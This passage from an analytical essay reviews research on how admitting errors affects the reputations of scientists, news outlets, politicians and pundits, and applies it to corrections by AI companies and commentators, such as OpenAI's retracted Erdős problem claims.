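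OpenAI also followed only some of the mathematicians' advice. As Constantin describes, they had asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI used a private model, gave only an average computing figure and published few of the prompts. This makes errors harder for outsiders to trace and could keep OpenAI's future count of corrections low.

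Corrections make the existing record more accurate, even if the speaker's next claim is no better. A mathematician who looks up the withdrawn papers today can see that the construction fails before trying to build on it. People who remember only Weil's post can't learn from its deletion what was wrong with it.

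## What admitting an error does to a speaker's reputation

People are more likely to correct themselves in public if their audience doesn't punish them for it. Most scientists who lose confidence in one of their findings keep quiet, and commentators whose income depends on public attention may have even more to lose. In experiments, audiences usually think better of people who admit a mistake than of people who deny it. But when an admission alerts the audience to a mistake it would never have noticed, the speaker tends to lose some trust.

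### What scientists fear and what their colleagues think

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to repeat a finding and blogged about it. They randomly assigned participants to imagine that the finding was their own or someone else's. In half the scenarios, the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other half, the scientist questioned the new study and stood by the finding.

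Participants rated the damage on 15 items, such as whether people would suspect questionable research practices. Higher scores mean a worse reputation.

| Average damage to reputation (1 to 5) | Admits being wrong | Stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| What scientists expected for themselves | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| How they judged another scientist | 2.09 | 2.38 |

The scientists expected a failure to hurt their own reputations much more than it would lower their opinion of another scientist, by about one standard deviation. The wording of the questions may explain some of this gap. Those who imagined their own failure predicted what "other scientists would" think, while those who judged someone else reported what "I would" think, and most people consider themselves fairer than average.

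That problem doesn't affect the comparison between admitting and denying. Participants judged another scientist about half a standard deviation less harshly if that scientist admitted being wrong. They also became slightly less suspicious of the scientist's other work. Participants who imagined admitting an error themselves had expected it to make others more suspicious of their other work, but on most measures they didn't expect it to affect their reputations much. Fear for their reputations may therefore explain only part of scientists' silence, as the earlier survey of those who had kept quiet also suggested.

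The scenarios were imaginary, and many participants came through Twitter, where scientists may be unusually keen on replication. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also argues that scientists may be right to worry about their reputations, citing a survey in which Americans rated the same researcher before and after a failed replication. The two arguments are compatible, since a failed replication can damage a scientist's reputation and denying it can make the damage worse.

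### Citations after a retraction

Retractions provide evidence from real careers. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues tracked citations to 45,039 earlier papers by scientists who had each had one paper retracted. They compared each paper with others from the same field and year with similar citation rates before the retraction.

When a paper was retracted and its authors had not reported the problem themselves, citations to their earlier work fell by an average of 6.9%, and by 12.5% after five years or more. The average author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost 2.4 citations a year, almost as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost. When the authors had reported the error themselves, their earlier work suffered no significant loss. The retracted papers eventually lost more than 80% of their citations whether or not the authors had reported the error.

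This apparently large reward for honesty could be a selection effect. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the errors that authors report themselves may be more innocent. Suppose that honest errors don't reduce authors' citations, whoever reports them, and that misconduct reduces them by 11.5%. If 60% of the retractions that authors didn't report involved misconduct, the average loss in that group would be 6.9%. If the retractions that authors did report involved only honest errors, that group would lose nothing. These invented figures reproduce the published pattern without any reward for admitting errors. A fairer test would compare honest errors that authors reported with honest errors that outsiders exposed.

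The cause of a retraction does matter for famous scientists. In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay and colleagues (2017) found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after a retraction, which is consistent with their colleagues concluding that the work had always been mediocre. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones in cases of fraud or misconduct, but there was no evidence of a difference for honest mistakes. Honest mistakes may still have harmed the reputations of both groups.

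The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) has corrected four of his published papers and thinks two of the errors could have justified retractions. He wrote that his career was still going well enough and that any harm to it from the corrections would be fair.

### How the public judges self-criticism

Members of the public also tend to prefer scientists who admit mistakes. *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, a University of Houston press release by Fickman, describes an experiment in which about 500 people read an invented news article about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. They rated a scientist who admitted being wrong as more expert, honest and well-meaning than one who stood by the finding or declined to comment. Fickman adds that such admissions increase the public's trust in science, but that effect was only indirect. People who trusted the scientist more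 also trusted science more, but average trust in science did not differ significantly between the groups.

Politicians seem to benefit from admitting errors too. *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician* (Henderson, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 736 participants read invented stories about politicians, including Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who either admitted a factual error or refused to. Participants rated those who admitted it as warmer and more competent, and supported them more. Neither the politician's party nor the participant's ideology made a significant difference.

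These studies compare admitting an error with refusing to, so they alone can't show whether admission helps or refusal hurts. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) adds a neutral group. In one part of its second study, 288 people read an interview with a psychologist about his earlier research. Depending on the version, he said he had no doubts about the results, said he had some doubts and considered the results preliminary, or didn't say whether he had doubts.

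| Average rating (1 to 6) | Denied any doubt | Didn't mention doubt | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Denying doubt clearly hurt the psychologist, but expressing it brought him no significant benefit over saying nothing. Self-criticism may therefore not increase people's trust in a speaker. The psychologist also expressed only doubts about his results, which is easier than admitting that a particular result was wrong.

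Promises to do better had a stronger effect. In another part of the study, readers rated the credibility of a researcher's future work at 4.31 if he promised to adopt reforms such as sharing his data, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. In the first study, with 337 people, a promise to adopt some reforms worked as well as a promise to adopt many. Readers gave the researcher credit for the promise alone. If they treat AI companies the same way, a company could regain trust after a false claim by promising better checks, whether or not it carries them out.

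Admitting an error can also make someone look less competent. Altenmüller and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Hendriks and colleagues in which people thought a science blogger less expert after he admitted an error, but rated his integrity and benevolence higher. The experiments compared criticism by the blogger with criticism by another expert, according to elb0's notes on a talk, *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*. The blogger had overstated a study's results, which might look like carelessness. In Altenmüller's first study, the self-critical researcher said he could now see weaknesses because he knew more about methods, and his perceived expertise didn't suffer. Explaining what one has learned may therefore protect a reputation for competence, although nobody tested the two kinds of admission side by side.

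Lu and Zhang (2025), in *When Scientists Share Their Struggles*, found a similar benefit on social media. The 1,843 participants in their experiment thought scientists who shared their failures had more integrity and were kinder and more open than scientists who shared only successes.

### Why a news outlet loses trust when it corrects itself

Experiments on news corrections seem to contradict these results. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had become an executioner for ISIS. They then randomly assigned each person a second feed with a retraction by the CBC, a post by a critic questioning the story, both, or neither.

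| What people saw next | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's post | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both scales have four points, and the changes are relative to people who saw neither message. Only 19% of the people who saw the retraction alone still thought the story was accurate, compared with 63% of those who saw neither message and 53% of those who saw only the critic's post. The loss of trust was small, about an eighth as large as the gain in accuracy, both in standard deviations. But the CBC got no measurable benefit from admitting the error before the critic spoke.

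The results differ from those for scientists mainly because the comparison groups knew different things. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's scenarios, everyone knew about the failed replication, so only the scientist's response was in question. In the news experiment, people who saw neither message never learned that the story was false. The retraction therefore gave its readers evidence of the CBC's error as well as its honesty, and the experiment measured the combined effect.

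That doesn't explain everything, because adding a retraction also reduced trust among people who had seen the critic's post. But the critic had only raised questions, while the retraction confirmed that the reporting was unreliable. The experiment also had no group that saw the CBC defend the story after it was proved false. The studies of scientists suggest that this would have reduced trust in the broadcaster more than a retraction.

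People can also resent corrections of other people's claims, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with admitting fault. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found in two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but reduced trust in the news, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited the reader's politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes similar results for journalists who correct a claim rather than confirm it.

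What the speaker expresses doubt about also matters. *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help (2024)* describes experiments in which scientists seemed humbler when they stressed the limits of their methods and results, but people then trusted the research less. Trust in the research did not fall when scientists expressed humility about themselves. It is often reasonable to trust research less after hearing about its weaknesses, and a commentator who cares about readers' calibration should sometimes want that.

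A Nieman Lab article by members of the CBC experiment's team argued that news outlets should accept a short-term loss of credibility. The experiment's results on readers' beliefs support this advice. But the experiment didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether an outlet that regularly corrects itself eventually regains their trust.

None of these experiments involved AI commentators, but their results suggest that how much a correction hurts a speaker's reputation depends on who already knows about the error. By the time Kevin Weil admitted that GPT-5 hadn't solved ten open Erdős problems, the owner of the problem website had said so publicly. Denying the error would probably have hurt Weil's reputation more than admitting it did. An AI company that privately discovers a flaw in its own test results is closer to the CBC's position, since many readers would first learn of the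 flaw from the correction.

### Why experts resist changing their minds

The economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole published a model in 1996 that explains why people might hide what they have learned. In the model, someone such as a manager makes a series of decisions based on private information. Observers see only the decisions and use them to judge the person's ability.

More able people get more precise information, so they have good reason to depart further from what everyone else believes. A newcomer who wants to look able will therefore depart further than her information justifies. Once she has a track record, the same desire makes her change her decisions less than she should, because a large change of mind would suggest that her earlier information was poor.

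A simplified example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose that half of all commentators are skilled and get their first judgment right 90% of the time, while the rest get it right 60% of the time. Each of them later learns the truth privately. If they are all honest, 10% of the skilled commentators and 40% of the unskilled ones will change their minds. A reader who sees a commentator do so should think the chance that she is skilled is

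$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.20$$

For a commentator who doesn't change her mind, the same calculation gives a 0.60 probability that she is skilled. Someone who knows she was wrong can therefore look three times as likely to be skilled if she says nothing as she would if she admitted the error.

Silence becomes risky if readers may find out anyway. Suppose that they would then put her chance of being skilled at only 10%, because she had hidden the error as well as made it. If the chance of discovery is $r$, her expected reputation is the same whether she hides the error or admits it when

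$$0.6(1-r) + 0.1r = 0.2$$

which gives $r = 0.8$. She does better by keeping quiet unless she thinks discovery is at least 80% likely. Readers might also come to expect everyone to hide mistakes. Silence would then tell them nothing and leave their estimate at 50%, but this only lowers the threshold to 75%.

The numbers in this example are invented, and they leave out honesty, friendship and other reasons for admitting a mistake. But the example fits the evidence from both scientists and news outlets. Audiences think less of someone when they learn of an error, and even less if that person denies it, so admitting the error prevents only the second loss.

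Checkable claims should therefore make it easier to admit mistakes. Once a public forecast's deadline has passed, anyone can check whether it failed, so the forecaster gains little by hiding a miss. The same reasoning suggests that AI commentators will update more willingly on public evidence than on private doubts. When a new test result surprises everyone, changing a forecast reveals little about the forecaster's earlier judgment. For example, Kokotajlo shortened his timelines in April 2026 partly because of published results. An executive who privately learns that a project has stalled can't point to public evidence to explain a changed forecast.

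The model's predictions are too pessimistic for some people. François Chollet publicly shortened his AGI timeline, and Ajeya Cotra explained at length how she had got AI revenue wrong. Their readers may value updating as a skill in itself, a possibility the model includes only for newcomers. Nobody has measured whether these admissions gained or lost them readers.

### Confidence and popularity

A speaker's reputation also depends on how confident the original claim sounded. Researchers reported in Scientific American that many people assume a true expert "knows all". That assumption favours people who never express doubt. Tetlock similarly found that the experts most popular with the media tended to be more overconfident.

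Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied sports predictions on Twitter. They coded how confident each prediction sounded, counting "crush" as more confident than "win", for example. They then compared the predictions with the results and with the growth in each pundit's following. Professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss, according to Shannon (2013), in *For pundits, it's better to be confident*. The professionals sounded more confident. Confidence brought pundits more followers than accuracy did, though accuracy also had an effect, which Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence* (2014) describes as small but statistically significant.

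The study doesn't show that followers believed the confident pundits. Sports fans may just enjoy bold language, and pundits who write boldly may also be funnier or post more often. AI commentary is partly entertainment too, but some of its readers are making decisions about careers, investments and laws, so they have more reason to care about accuracy.

Experiments that control what the audience learns have more encouraging results. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a fictional trial. At first, people found a witness who was confident about everything more credible than one who was unsure of a detail. But when both witnesses turned out to be wrong about that detail, people preferred the one who had been unsure of it. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong,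 as long as they could see the advisers' results. When results were unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's past performance if the adviser sounded confident.

If readers of AI commentary behave the same way, they will be least likely to look up the records of the commentators who most need checking. A scorecard on a separate website would then do little to discourage overconfidence. Journalists could help by putting a speaker's past results next to each new prediction, so that readers see them without searching.

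How speakers express confidence also affects their reputation after an error. In experiments published in 2019, Tenney and colleagues found that once people saw how badly overconfident speakers had performed, they punished those who had put their confidence into words. Speakers who had conveyed the same confidence through their manner kept most of their advantage, because they could deny having claimed anything. They lost it when their manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. By analogy, an executive who calls a target "plausible" in a tone of complete assurance may impress an audience as much as one who gives it a 90% chance, and will have less to admit if the target is missed.
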